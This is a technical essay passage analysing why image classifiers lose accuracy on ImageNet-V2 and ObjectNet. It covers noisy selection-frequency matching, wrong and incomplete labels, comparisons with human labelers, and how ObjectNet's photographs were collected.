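Recht and colleagues matched their new images to the old ones on selection frequency, and measured nearly equal values for the two sets, 73% and 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that this agreement is misleading. Only about ten workers rated each image, so the measurements were noisy, and matching on noisy measurements can leave one set harder than the other. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that this effect accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points that models lose on ImageNet-V2.

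### Matching on noisy measurements

An image that ten workers put at 0.8 might have come out at 0.7 or 0.9 with another ten. The image's true selection frequency is the share of workers who would select it if an unlimited number were asked. Repeated measurements of one image average out to its true frequency, but the average true frequency of all images measured at 0.8 can differ from 0.8. Some of these images have a higher true frequency but happened to get strict or careless workers, and others have a lower one but got lenient workers. The balance between the two depends on the collection the images come from.

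Suppose every image has a true frequency of either 0.9 or 0.6. Images with a true frequency of 0.9 make up 70% of the old test set but only 30% of the pool of new candidates. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers choose an image is 19.4% if its true frequency is 0.9 and 12.1% if it is 0.6.

| | Old test set | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images that are 0.9 images chosen by eight workers | 0.7 × 0.194 = 0.136 | 0.3 × 0.194 = 0.058 |
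| Share of all images that are 0.6 images chosen by eight workers | 0.3 × 0.121 = 0.036 | 0.7 × 0.121 = 0.085 |
| Share of 0.9 images among those chosen by eight workers | 79% | 41% |
| Expected true frequency of an image chosen by eight workers | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Replacing an old image chosen by eight workers with a new one chosen by eight workers therefore usually gives a worse image. If someone matches the whole set this way, for every count from zero to ten, only 55% of the new images will be of the better kind, instead of 70%. The true frequency will average 0.76 in the new set and 0.81 in the old one, but the measured frequency will average 0.81 in both because the matching made them equal.

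The real collections differed in the same direction. ImageNet's images had already passed a screening in which most workers had to accept them, while the new candidates were unscreened search results from Flickr.

Checking the match with the measurements used to make it cannot reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times, and only flipping them again would distinguish them from the rigged ones.

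They also worked out how the error depends on the number of workers in a simplified case. Let the true frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Let those in the old set follow the same kind of curve with parameters α + 1 and β, which puts more weight on high frequencies. After matching with n workers per image, the distribution of true frequencies in the new set is

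n/(n + α + β) × (old set's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (pool's distribution).

The new set is therefore a blend of the distribution the matchers were aiming for and the unscreened pool they started with. With α = β = 2, the unscreened pool contributes 29% with ten workers per image and 9% with forty. The formula does not include the number of images, so a larger test set would not reduce the error.

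### Measuring the frequencies again

To see whether this had happened to ImageNet-V2, Engstrom and colleagues showed all of its images, and a subset of the old validation images, to new workers on Mechanical Turk. Each grid of 48 pictures contained 10 old images of a class, 10 from ImageNet-V2, 22 other Flickr candidates and 6 pictures of other classes as controls. Forty workers judged each image. They selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7% of the time (both ±0.1 points). ImageNet-V2's rate was therefore 4.5 points lower than that of the old images, although it had earlier appeared to be 2 points higher.

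Both figures are much higher than in the original study, so the two groups of workers clearly did the task somewhat differently. Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a record of accepted work and paid them about twice as much. They also shuffled the pictures for each worker and prevented anyone from judging the same image twice, and their grids contained more suitable pictures. The workers could not tell which test set a picture came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally, but the comparison relies on that assumption.

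For this reason they also looked for the effect in the original workers' answers, in three ways:

- They repeated the matching with fewer workers per image, which should make the new set harder. Going from ten workers to five increased the models' accuracy drop from about 12 points to 14.
- They matched images using five workers' answers and kept the other answers for checking. The new images had an average frequency of 0.71 according to the answers used for matching, but 0.69 according to the rest. The old images stayed at 0.71.
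- They removed the worst candidates from the pool, using answers that played no part in the matching, and then matched again. The resulting set had nearly the same measured frequency as before, but models scored about 3 points higher on it.

The third result is especially hard to explain without the proposed mechanism, because the quality of the starting pool would have made little difference if the matching had worked.

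The second check found a difference of only about 2 points in average frequency, less than half the difference found with the new workers. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the average is a poor guide to the effect on model accuracy. If half of the workers had ignored the task and selected nothing, the difference between the averages would be halved even though the images were the same. The original data contain too few answers per image to estimate the full effect, so the size of the correction is based only on the new workers' answers.

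### From selection frequency to model accuracy

The next step was to estimate how models would have scored if the matching had worked. In the worked example, a model that correctly classifies 80% of images with a true frequency of 0.9 and 50% of those with a true frequency of 0.6, whether they are old or new, would score 71% on the old set and 66.4% on the badly matched new one. This 4.6-point drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of images.

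Reweighting the new images can undo this. If the better images make up 70% of the old set and 55% of the new one, each of them counts about 1.27 times (70/55) and each of the others about 0.67 times (30/45). For real images, whose frequencies vary continuously, the adjusted accuracy is

∫ g(s) p₁(s) ds,

where g(s) is the model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 images with true frequency s, and p₁(s) describes how common that frequency is in the old set. The difference between the adjusted accuracy and the ordinary ImageNet-V2 accuracy is the part of the drop that selection frequency explains. The rest is the difference between the adjusted accuracy and the accuracy on the old set.

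Nobody can observe true frequencies, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the adjusted accuracy in three ways. The simplest treated the frequencies measured with forty workers as exact. Even forty answers are noisy, so this repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale and corrects too little.

The second method, the jackknife, estimates the remaining error by leaving out one worker at a time. It uses the change in the result between 39 and 40 workers to estimate how much further the result would change with an unlimited number. This assumes that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of workers. The error in these data departed slightly from that pattern, in a way that suggests the jackknife also corrects too little.

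The third method models the noise directly. It treats each worker's answer as a coin toss weighted by the image's true frequency. It then combines three beta distributions to find the distribution of true frequencies that best accounts for the workers' answers. A smooth curve, fitted in a similar way, estimates model accuracy at each true frequency.

| Method | Accuracy drop left unexplained (points) | Share of the drop explained |
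|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 | – |
| Measured frequencies, forty workers | 5.7 | 51% |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | 61% |
| Fitted model of the noise | 3.6 | 69% |

The main published figure is the last one, 3.6 ± 1.5 points out of an original drop of 11.7 ± 1.0, averaged over more than 100 models. The weaker claim that selection explains at least half of the drop needs only the first correction, which does not depend on fitted curves.

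The correction also weakens one argument against overuse of the old test set, which is that the line relating new to old accuracy has a slope above 1. In the data of Engstrom and colleagues, the slope was 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it, so it could be slightly below 1. Even at 0.92, the bottom of that range, their most accurate model would have lost less than two percentage points more than their least accurate one, so there is still no sign of severe overfitting.

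### What the estimate assumes

The fitted model treats workers as interchangeable, but some people select generously and others rarely select anything, whatever the picture. Engstrom and colleagues did not model these differences and expected that doing so would explain more of the drop. They got similar results when they used fewer than half of the workers, or a distribution with several times as many parameters.

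The workers of 2010 to 2012 may also have had a slightly different idea of what counts as, say, a throne from those who judged ImageNet-V2, which would be another source of bias. Only the old images have satisfied both groups, so they could be better examples of their classes even when present-day workers select old and new images equally often. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this effect, which could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points. Tuning to the old test set or a real difference in the kinds of photographs could also contribute.

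The calculation compares images that workers select equally often, so it removes the combined effect of everything that goes along with selection frequency, such as small objects, clutter or doubtful labels. Saying that selection frequency "explained" a drop therefore does not identify which of these make images hard for the models. *From ImageNet to Image Classification (2020)*, a study of ImageNet's labelling, found that classes with higher selection frequencies tend to have higher model accuracy, but not uniformly. For instance, nearly every worker may accept the label on a picture of several objects, but the picture can still be hard for a model to match to that label.

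### Why harder images do not explain the human result

Three of the four makers of ImageNet-V2 also co-wrote the robustness study by Taori and colleagues, and they met this criticism during its peer review. One reviewer objected to using ImageNet-V2 as the main example of a natural shift, arguing that Engstrom and colleagues had traced almost all of the drop to the replication process. Taori and colleagues responded by pointing to the human results of Shankar and colleagues. The reviewer then wrote that these results had changed their view of the drop, though they still considered ObjectNet the better example. The published paper kept ImageNet-V2 as its lead example.

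The response is sound but limited. The labelers and the models classified the same photographs, so any bias in their selection applied to both. If the new images were harder for everyone, the labelers should have lost accuracy too, but none of the five lost as much as one percentage point.

For a model at 78% on the old images, the 8.1-point drop that selection explains is about 0.23 on the probit scale. The five labelers averaged about 95% on the old images, so the same probit loss would lower their accuracy by nearly 3 points. Their average drop was 0.5 points, with a margin of error that extends to at most 2.4. This calculation is rough because it mixes top-1 scores for models with multi-label scores for people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it suggests that the selection of images affected the labelers less than it affected the models.

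The same calculation is much less informative about the 3.6 points of the drop that selection does not explain. Those points correspond to about 0.12 on the probit scale, or 1.3 points at the labelers' level of accuracy, and the human experiment was too small to rule out a drop of that size. If models lost only 3.6 points on a new test set with properly matched frequencies, a study with five people and 1,000 images per set could easily fail to show any difference between people and models.

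### What the models failed at

After the correction, most of the 12-point drop in model accuracy on ImageNet-V2 can be attributed to how its images were selected. Models are less accurate on images whose labels fewer people endorse, and ImageNet-V2 contains more of those images than the original test set. When true selection frequency is held equal, the estimated drop is a third as large. Before the correction, the new photographs seemed just as good as the old ones, so the full drop suggested that models had learned something peculiar to the old collection.

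The labelers' advantage over models is therefore largely that they stay accurate on pictures that crowd workers are less willing to accept. A crowd worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may miss a small object or be unsure whether a dog is a Lhasa apso. The labelers had training, reference pictures and unlimited time, so an image with a low selection frequency isn't necessarily hard for them.

Less practised people might therefore be more affected by the shift than the five labelers were. The remeasurement offers a hint, because it also compares how untrained people respond to the two sets. Workers rejected 14.8% of the old images and 19.3% of the new ones. This is not an accuracy drop in the usual sense, since the workers were confirming a class name they had been given, and some rejections may have been correct because the label was wrong. But the two sets are not equivalent for people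 in every task, even if careful experts score the same on both.

A more direct test would be to compare the labelers' accuracy on images with high and low selection frequencies. If their accuracy hardly changed while the models' fell steeply on the low-frequency images, that would confirm that the labelers are less sensitive than the models to whatever makes crowd workers less likely to select an image.

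### Two corrections that cannot be combined by subtraction

Shankar and colleagues found that models still lose 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-V2 when any correct label counts. This drop is not directly comparable to the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained, because it is in multi-label accuracy without reweighting, while theirs is in top-1 accuracy after reweighting for selection frequency.

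The two corrections can't simply be added together, probably because they overlap. Selection frequency accounts for about 8 points of the original drop, and counting every correct label removes roughly 4 to 7, which would total 12 to 15 points when the drop was only 11.7. Shankar and colleagues describe a photograph of a wedding party whose label is "picket fence", after a fence in the background. In a picture like this, some crowd workers may overlook the fence, which lowers the picture's selection frequency, and a model may answer "gown", which is an error under top-1 scoring. Reweighting would make the picture count for less and multi-label scoring would mark the answer correct, so both corrections would reduce the effect of the same error.

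The overlap is only partial, because some pictures of several objects have labels that almost every worker accepts. Reweighting does not correct for these pictures, and they may matter a good deal. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* cites the 3.6-point estimate but attributes much of the drop to a higher proportion of images with several correct labels in ImageNet-V2. The studies' published averages are not enough to tell how much of the drop would remain after both corrections. That would require calculating multi-label accuracy on the reweighted images for both the models and the human labelers. Comparing the models' corrected 3.6-point drop with the labelers' uncorrected scores would favour the models, since only the models' results would have been adjusted for the harder images.

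## How much of the gap is due to wrong or incomplete labels?

Labels can be wrong or incomplete, and reweighting by selection frequency does not measure how much of the models' drop comes from this. A wrong label names a class that is not in the image. An incomplete label is correct but omits other classes that are also correct. Either kind can cause a person's or model's correct answer to be marked wrong.

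### What a wrong label costs a person and a model

Suppose an observer names something that really is in the picture for a share *a* of the images, and a share *w* of the labels are wrong. If the observer almost never gives the wrong label by accident, the measured accuracy is a(1 − w). When the share of wrong labels rises from w₁ to w₂ between two test sets, the observer loses

a(w₂ − w₁),

even if the new photographs are just as easy to recognise. In the following example, the share rises from 5% to 10%.

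| | True accuracy (%) | Measured with 5% wrong labels (%) | Measured with 10% wrong labels (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95 | 90.25 | 85.5 | 4.75 |
| Model | 80 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 4.0 |

Wrong labels lower the person's score slightly more than the model's, because the person gives more correct answers that can be marked wrong. Wrong labels that affect everyone equally therefore cannot explain why people lose less accuracy than models. They probably don't explain the whole drop on ImageNet-V2 either, because the share of wrong labels would have to rise by almost 15 points to take 11.7 points off a model with a true accuracy of 80%.

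Scoring people and models against different labels changes how their accuracy drops compare. If the model in the table is scored on the dataset's labels and the person on corrected labels, the model drops 4 points and the person drops none. Anyone who compares a new model's top-1 drop with the trained labelers' multi-label drop makes this mistake.

Labels can also favour the people who helped to write them. Suppose reviewers overlook small objects or misidentify animals, and so reject 1% of a model's correct answers on the old images and 4% on the new ones, but never reject their own correct answers. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on both sets would then appear to drop by almost 3 points, while the reviewers' own scores would be unaffected. If the reviewers rejected the model's correct answers at the same rate on both sets, its measured drop would hardly differ from its true drop.

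Models may also have learned the mistakes in the labels. ImageNet's training and validation labels came from the same process, so a model can learn a recurring error and be marked correct for repeating it. If *r* is the chance that an observer gives the wrong label on a wrongly labelled image, measured accuracy becomes *a*(1 − *w*) + *rw*, where *a* is accuracy on correctly labelled images and *w* is the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose 11% of the labels are wrong in both sets, but *r* falls from 40% to 15% for a model because the new set has different mistakes. The model's measured accuracy drops by 2.75 points, while the accuracy of a person who never learned the old mistakes doesn't change.

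### Pictures with more than one correct label

Incomplete labels need a slightly different calculation. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *m* the share of images with several correct labels, and *q* the chance that a correct answer to such an image matches the label in the dataset. Top-1 accuracy is then a(1 − m(1 − q)), and a rise in *m* from m₁ to m₂ lowers it by a(1 − q)(m₂ − m₁). The result depends heavily on how many images with several correct labels each test set contains, and published counts differ widely.

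*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) relabeled the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 and found that 47.88% have at least two labels. This is the highest count for the dataset, and about half of those images have three or more. A strong classifier, EVA-02, first listed the 20 most likely classes for each image. Two annotators from a group of 14 then marked the classes they could see, using ten example pictures of each class. One of five more experienced annotators reviewed the 6,425 images where the two disagreed or left out the dataset's own label.

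A follow-up from the same group, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, used this key to compare 315 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2, but the gap was only 0 to 11 points when any correct label counted. The paper concludes that most of the drop in top-1 accuracy comes from scoring each image against a single label.

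It also reports a stricter measure, on which the gap shrinks to between 0 and 6 points. For an image with three correct labels, this measure uses the model's top three guesses. Results are averaged within each group of images that have the same number of labels, then across groups, so a small group of images with many labels counts as much as the large group with one. The smaller gap is partly a result of this weighting. The printed formula also gives credit for every absent class that the model leaves out, which would put all scores above 98%, but the published scores on a related test are around 70%. It is therefore hard to know exactly what this gap measures.

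Shankar and colleagues also accepted any correct label, but still found that every model's accuracy dropped by 5 to 8 points. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that they labeled both test sets with the same procedure, while the 2024 comparison combined two sets of labels made in different ways.

Its answer key for ImageNet was ReaL ("reassessed labels"), from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). That paper used six models to propose classes for each validation image. If all six agreed with the original label, the image kept that label without human review, so 25,111 of the 50,000 images could not gain a second label even if they showed other objects. About 29% of the images that people re-examined turned out to have several labels.

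Over the whole set, ReaL gives several labels to about 16% of the images it keeps. Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators looked at every image, found twice that share, 33.3%. Much of the rise from 16% to 48% in the 2024 comparison thus comes from annotators examining ImageNet-V2 more thoroughly. More complete labels allow more answers to count as correct, which raises scores on ImageNet-V2 and narrows the gap. Consistent with this, the median model did slightly better on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet among images with two or more labels.

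Another difference between the keys could have the opposite effect. ReaL drops 3,163 images (6.3%) because its raters accepted no class for them, while the ImageNet-V2 key lacks labels for only 1.29% of its images. If the dropped images were unusually hard, excluding them raised scores on the old set and widened the gap.

The difference between the two sets is much smaller in Shankar and colleagues' test images. According to Anzaku and colleagues, 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNet-V2 images in that test had several correct labels. With 1,000 images per set, this 4.4-point difference has a margin of error of 4.1 points. By the formula, it would lower an observer's measured accuracy by 2 points if their true accuracy were 90% and they had even odds of naming the dataset's label when several were correct. The rise from 16% to 48% would lower it by more than 14 points, which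 exceeds the entire drop.

However, models learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. In ReaL, most images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on 29.9% of these images, but the best models that Beyer and colleagues tested matched it on 71.1%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found a similar pattern in pictures with several objects. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures, the ImageNet label was not what people considered the main object, but models still predicted that label well above chance.

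If ImageNet-V2 follows these habits less closely, models lose an advantage on it that people never had. That loss would lower top-1 accuracy but not multi-label accuracy, so Shankar and colleagues' figure of 5 to 8 points is the better one to compare with the human results. Their study used fewer images and older models than the 2024 comparison, so it can't show whether the best recent models lose less. But it scored people and models by the same standard on both test sets. If the 2024 comparison had scored people with its two mismatched sets of labels, they might well have appeared more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet.

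### How many of ImageNet's labels are wrong?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had crowd workers check them. Volkov and colleagues used a slower method, which produced new annotations called ReImageNet, and estimated about 12%.

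The seven annotators were trained for the task, but none was an expert in the subjects of the pictures. They worked on related classes in groups so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its images and wrote down what each class actually contained. The annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. Their software suggested boxes and classes, and for difficult species they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked wildlife photographs. By tracing one picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, the team found that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species.

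There are two main kinds of wrong label. About 8.3% of the validation images contain objects from ImageNet classes, but not from the labeled class. Another 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class, so no answer to them can be right.

Careful annotators still disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of these images. Both sets of annotators judged 3,008 labels wrong, about 6%, but ReImageNet's rejected another 2,402 and ReaL's another 4,448. A figure such as 12% therefore depends on how the annotators defined the classes and how many of an image's objects they noticed.

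ReImageNet also shows that models have learned some of the dataset's mistakes. EVA-02's predictions matched 91.3% of the original labels on images that contain at least one ImageNet class, even though 8.6% of those labels are wrong. The model missed about 3% of the correctly labelled images, so to reach 91.3% it must have repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled ones.

General-purpose vision-language models, which do not depend on ImageNet's labels in the same way, show the reverse pattern. On wrongly labelled images containing one class, GPT-5.4 named the true class 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. On correctly labelled images containing one class, EVA-02 scored 97% and GPT-5.4 81%. Scoring with the new annotations raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05 points. Some of this difference may arise because the annotators' software showed them predictions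 from vision-language models, which could have biased them towards those models' answers. Still, a classifier trained on ImageNet evidently gets some credit on the old test set that an observer without that training would not get.

### Estimating the wrong labels in newer test sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet without relabeling either dataset, using the agreement between two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2. To test this method, they took the images in the original ImageNet validation set for which both models named the same class, and checked that class against ReImageNet. The class was wrong for 4.74% of these images, so the two models are rarely wrong when they agree.

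In the same test on ImageNet-V2, the two models agreed on 6,801 images, and their shared answer differed from the dataset's label 11.15% of the time. If the models were still wrong in only 4.74% of cases, the labels must account for the remaining 6.41%, or 436 images. The ObjectNet comparison uses only the classes it shares with ImageNet. Shared answers differed from the labels 5.30% of the time on the old images and 8.96% of the time on the 11,916 ObjectNet images where the models agreed. That difference also amounts to 436 images.

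These figures are lower bounds only if the two models are as reliable on the new pictures as on the old. Volkov and colleagues call them lower bounds because they leave out wrong labels on images where the models disagree. But if the new pictures are harder, the models will make the same mistake more often, and the method will count those mistakes as wrong labels. With a shared error rate of 7% on ImageNet-V2, for example, the estimate would fall from 436 wrong labels to about 280. The method relies on the assumption that these models have no accuracy drop of their own, so it is a poor way to find out whether labels explain the drop.

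The two rates are also scored differently. The shared answer counts as correct on the old images if it names any object that the annotators boxed, but on the new images it has to match a single label. If both models predict "monitor" for a picture labelled "desk", the answer is correct on the old set and a mismatch on the new one. Incomplete labels therefore account for part of the difference between the rates, and neither rate is the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. For ObjectNet, part of the difference may also come from both models naming another object in the room, such as a table under the object that the photographer meant to show.

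Guo estimated that share for all of ImageNet-V2 in two ways. The first was to count a label as wrong if its class was missing from Anzaku and colleagues' human annotations. The second was to take a sample of 400 images and count a label as wrong if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both rejected it. Guo corrected the second estimate for how often the two models had been mistaken on ImageNet. The table shows each estimate beside the most comparable figure for the old set.

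| Who judged the labels | Wrong labels in ImageNet (%) | Wrong labels in ImageNet-V2 (%) | Effect on a person with a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, choosing from classes that models proposed | 15.7 | 11.9 | gains 3.6 points |
| ReImageNet's annotators; two models corrected to match them | 11.1 | 13.1 | loses 1.9 points |

The two estimates differ on which test set has more wrong labels. The first may be too low for ImageNet-V2, because annotators had a longer list of classes to accept for that set. The second is imprecise, because the two models had found only 47% of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images. By both estimates, the difference between the sets is far below the 15 points needed for wrong labels to explain the whole drop.

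### Images that every model gets wrong

Of the 726 ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, 67% have wrong labels, compared with 11.9% of the whole set. Guo notes that Meding and colleagues had already found in 2022 that images missed by all models were disproportionately mislabeled or impossible to classify.

Wrong labels are concentrated among these images because the 66 classifiers rarely all miss a correctly labelled image. About 1,190 of the 10,000 images (11.9%) have wrong labels, and all 66 classifiers missed 484 of them. They all missed only 242 of the roughly 8,810 correctly labelled images, so an image with a wrong label was about 15 times as likely to be missed by every classifier. The share of wrong labels was lower under looser criteria, at 43% of the images that at least 50 classifiers missed and 27% of those that a single ResNet-50 missed.

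The 67% figure describes 7% of the test set, and most of a model's errors lie elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that wrong labels cause two-thirds of the accuracy drop. Guo's figures for the ResNet-50 allow a more direct estimate because they can be used to exclude the wrongly labelled images from both sets. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
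|---|---|---|
| Images it misclassified (%) | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| Wrong labels among those images (%) | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels in the whole set (%) | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Top-1 accuracy on all images (%) | 76.5 | 63.2 |
| Top-1 accuracy on correctly labelled images (%) | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| Wrongly labelled images where it gave the dataset's label (%) | 42 | 16 |

Excluding the wrongly labelled images shrinks the drop from 13.3 points to about 11.4, so wrong labels account for roughly 2 points. Most of those 2 points come from the last row. The model predicted the incorrect label for 42% of the wrongly labelled images in ImageNet but only 16% in ImageNet-V2, as expected if it had learned errors typical of ImageNet. The larger group of classifiers shows the same pattern. All 66 failed to predict the given label for only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrongly labelled images, compared with 41% in ImageNet-V2.

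This estimate is rough because it relies on ReImageNet to identify wrong labels in the old set and on Anzaku and colleagues' annotators in the new one. The correctly labelled images also include pictures with several objects, where the ResNet-50 loses points for naming an object other than the labelled one. When Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct label, their ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 8.4 points, with a margin of 3.5. Together, the two results suggest that wrong labels explain about 2 points of this model's top-1 drop and incomplete labels about 3, which leaves around 8 that better labels would not remove. Because the images and annotators differed, only the order of magnitude is reliable.

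Some clear errors remain even with better labels. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that about 40% of the best models' apparent mistakes on ImageNet were errors obvious to a human reviewer.

### Who decides what is correct?

Every set of corrected labels relies on someone's judgement, and models now play a large part in the process. For ReaL, Beyer and colleagues started with 19 models and 256 images labelled by five experts. They chose the group of models with the highest share of correct proposals among groups that covered more than 97% of the experts' labels. The six chosen models covered 97.1%, but only 28.3% of their proposals were correct, so people had to check them. Five raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each proposed class, and a statistical method gave more weight to the more reliable raters. For animals, which raters often could not tell apart, the original label counted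 as a sixth vote.

As with Shankar and colleagues' key before its final review, a correct answer counts as an error if none of the models proposed it, which can lower people's scores. The 97.1% coverage suggests that this would be uncommon, and Beyer and colleagues reduced the risk further by always adding the original label to the proposals. Nobody re-examined the images where all six models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes they shared there went undetected. In 2020, several recent models were already more accurate than the original labels when scored with this key.

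The question format also affects which labels people accept. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, crowd workers saw one class at a time and said whether an image contained it, much as the original ImageNet workers had done. For nearly 40% of images, they accepted some other class at least as often as the dataset's label. They often accepted several classes even for a picture of a single object. When they saw the candidates side by side and had to choose, they accepted far fewer.

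In the same study, crowd workers checking models' answers accepted the best models' predictions, including many that counted as errors, almost as often as the dataset's own labels. This shows that top-1 accuracy underrates the models, but also that the workers could not distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one. When they chose the main object from a short list that included the dataset's label, their choice matched that label on only about 80% of images. Labels made by such workers could not show that a model, or a trained labeler, was more accurate than the workers themselves.

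Volkov and colleagues conclude from their own annotation work that a vision-language model now labels images better than crowd workers without training or expertise, and that people and models together do better than either alone. They did not test this in a controlled comparison on the same images. The closest evidence is an earlier case study in which trained annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. They adopted the model's answer, or added it to their own, in about half of the cases and kept their original answer in the rest. The model was therefore often a useful check on trained people, but the case study gives no reason to think it could replace them.

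A rater may also reject a correct label because the object is hard to recognise. In part of Guo's study, a volunteer judged 32 ObjectNet images that the model CLIP had failed to classify however the image was zoomed, and called 66% of the labels wrong. But ObjectNet's photographers knew which object they were photographing, so its labels do not depend on anyone recognising the object afterwards. Guo therefore warns that some of the labels judged wrong may belong to objects that can't be recognised from the picture.

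## How well do people recognise the objects in ObjectNet?

A photograph could enter ImageNet or ImageNet-V2 only if crowd workers recognised the object in it. For ObjectNet, people were paid to photograph objects chosen in advance. Its labels therefore depend less on anyone recognising the object, but a second person might not be able to name it from the picture. The human accuracy reported with the dataset is about 95%, from a preliminary test of seven people.

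### Photographs made to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed ObjectNet to have random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Pictures online tend to show chairs upright and plates in kitchens, and a model can learn to rely on these patterns.

The team listed 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that were, for example, hard to move, unsafe, private or poorly defined (people could not agree on what an armband is), and another 52 that too few people owned. That left 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

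About 6,000 crowd workers then took the photographs at home with a phone app. The app listed ten object names, and workers picked one they had or asked for ten more. It offered rarer objects more often to keep the classes about equal in size. Workers saw a description of one to four words but no example picture, so that they would not look for one particular kind of teapot, for example. Only forks and spoons came with a rough sketch.

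The app also assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation without showing the object, using a plain box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from its usual position to the required one. The box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the real object with it. Workers came within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation.

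Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. About 23% of the submissions were pictures of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object. Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers would have photographed objects against the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. Barbu and colleagues say they removed the pictures of screens because these are very easy for models to recognise. They removed all such pictures rather than individual images that a model had classified correctly, so this is much less of a problem than the selection behind ImageNet-A.

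The people who checked the photographs had instructions to reject an image only if it clearly broke the rules, because stricter checking would have filtered out objects that are hard for people to recognise. The team was fairly confident in the doubtful images that remained, because workers tended to do nearly all of their assignments correctly or nearly all of them wrongly.

Under this policy, ObjectNet's images were not checked for whether people could recognise the objects, as ImageNet's had been. We should therefore expect people to be somewhat less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even if unusual rooms and rotations do not make objects harder to recognise.

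### What the controls leave out

The app controlled the room but not the place in the room, the lighting or the amount of clutter. Workers chose how to keep an object in an awkward position, and some held it in their hands. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2019), where the paper appeared, objected that held or unnaturally placed objects introduced a bias of their own, and also noted that the design did not vary occlusion or clutter.

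Rotation is only partly random, because some objects are easier to turn than others and a soft object such as a sweater has no fixed shape. All the objects are indoor things that a person can safely move.

ObjectNet's objects also differ from ImageNet's in ways that no one specified. MIT CSAIL, which led the project, says in its announcement, *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, that many of the photographs come from outside the United States. For instance, some of the ripe oranges are green. A model or a person may therefore fail on an image because the kind of object is unfamiliar, even if its pose is ordinary.

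### How far the models of 2019 fell

Barbu and colleagues tested six models trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet images of the same classes, whether the models had one guess or five. MIT CSAIL describes a fall from as much as 97% to between 50% and 55%. These must be top-5 figures, because no model of the time came near 97% with a single guess. Better models scored higher on both datasets, but the gap did not narrow.

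To see how much each control contributed, the team broke down ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy by room, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the four rooms from best to worst, then averaged accuracy across classes at each rank. The best and worst rooms differed by 15 points. The same method gave gaps of 20 points for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. The team concluded that the three controls explain much of the drop, and that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels in the more favourable conditions.

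These three figures probably overstate the effects. Ranking the rooms by accuracy produces a gap even if the room makes no difference, because accuracy varies by chance. Each shared class has about 164 images, or 41 per room. If a model had a 29% chance of classifying each image correctly (ResNet-152's approximate accuracy), whatever the room, its best and worst rooms for a class would still differ by nearly 15 points on average. For the three viewpoints, the expected gap is about 10 points. These gaps would be smaller for classes that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, but chance could still account for a large part of the published differences. Choosing the best room on half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other half would have avoided the problem.

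The gap between the best and worst conditions also overstates how much a control lowers average accuracy. If accuracy is spread evenly between the two, moving every image to the best room gains only half of the 15 points. The three figures add up to 50, close to the total drop, but they don't necessarily account for all of it. Controlled experiments that rotate one object at a time are better evidence about rotation.

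### Does practice on ObjectNet help?

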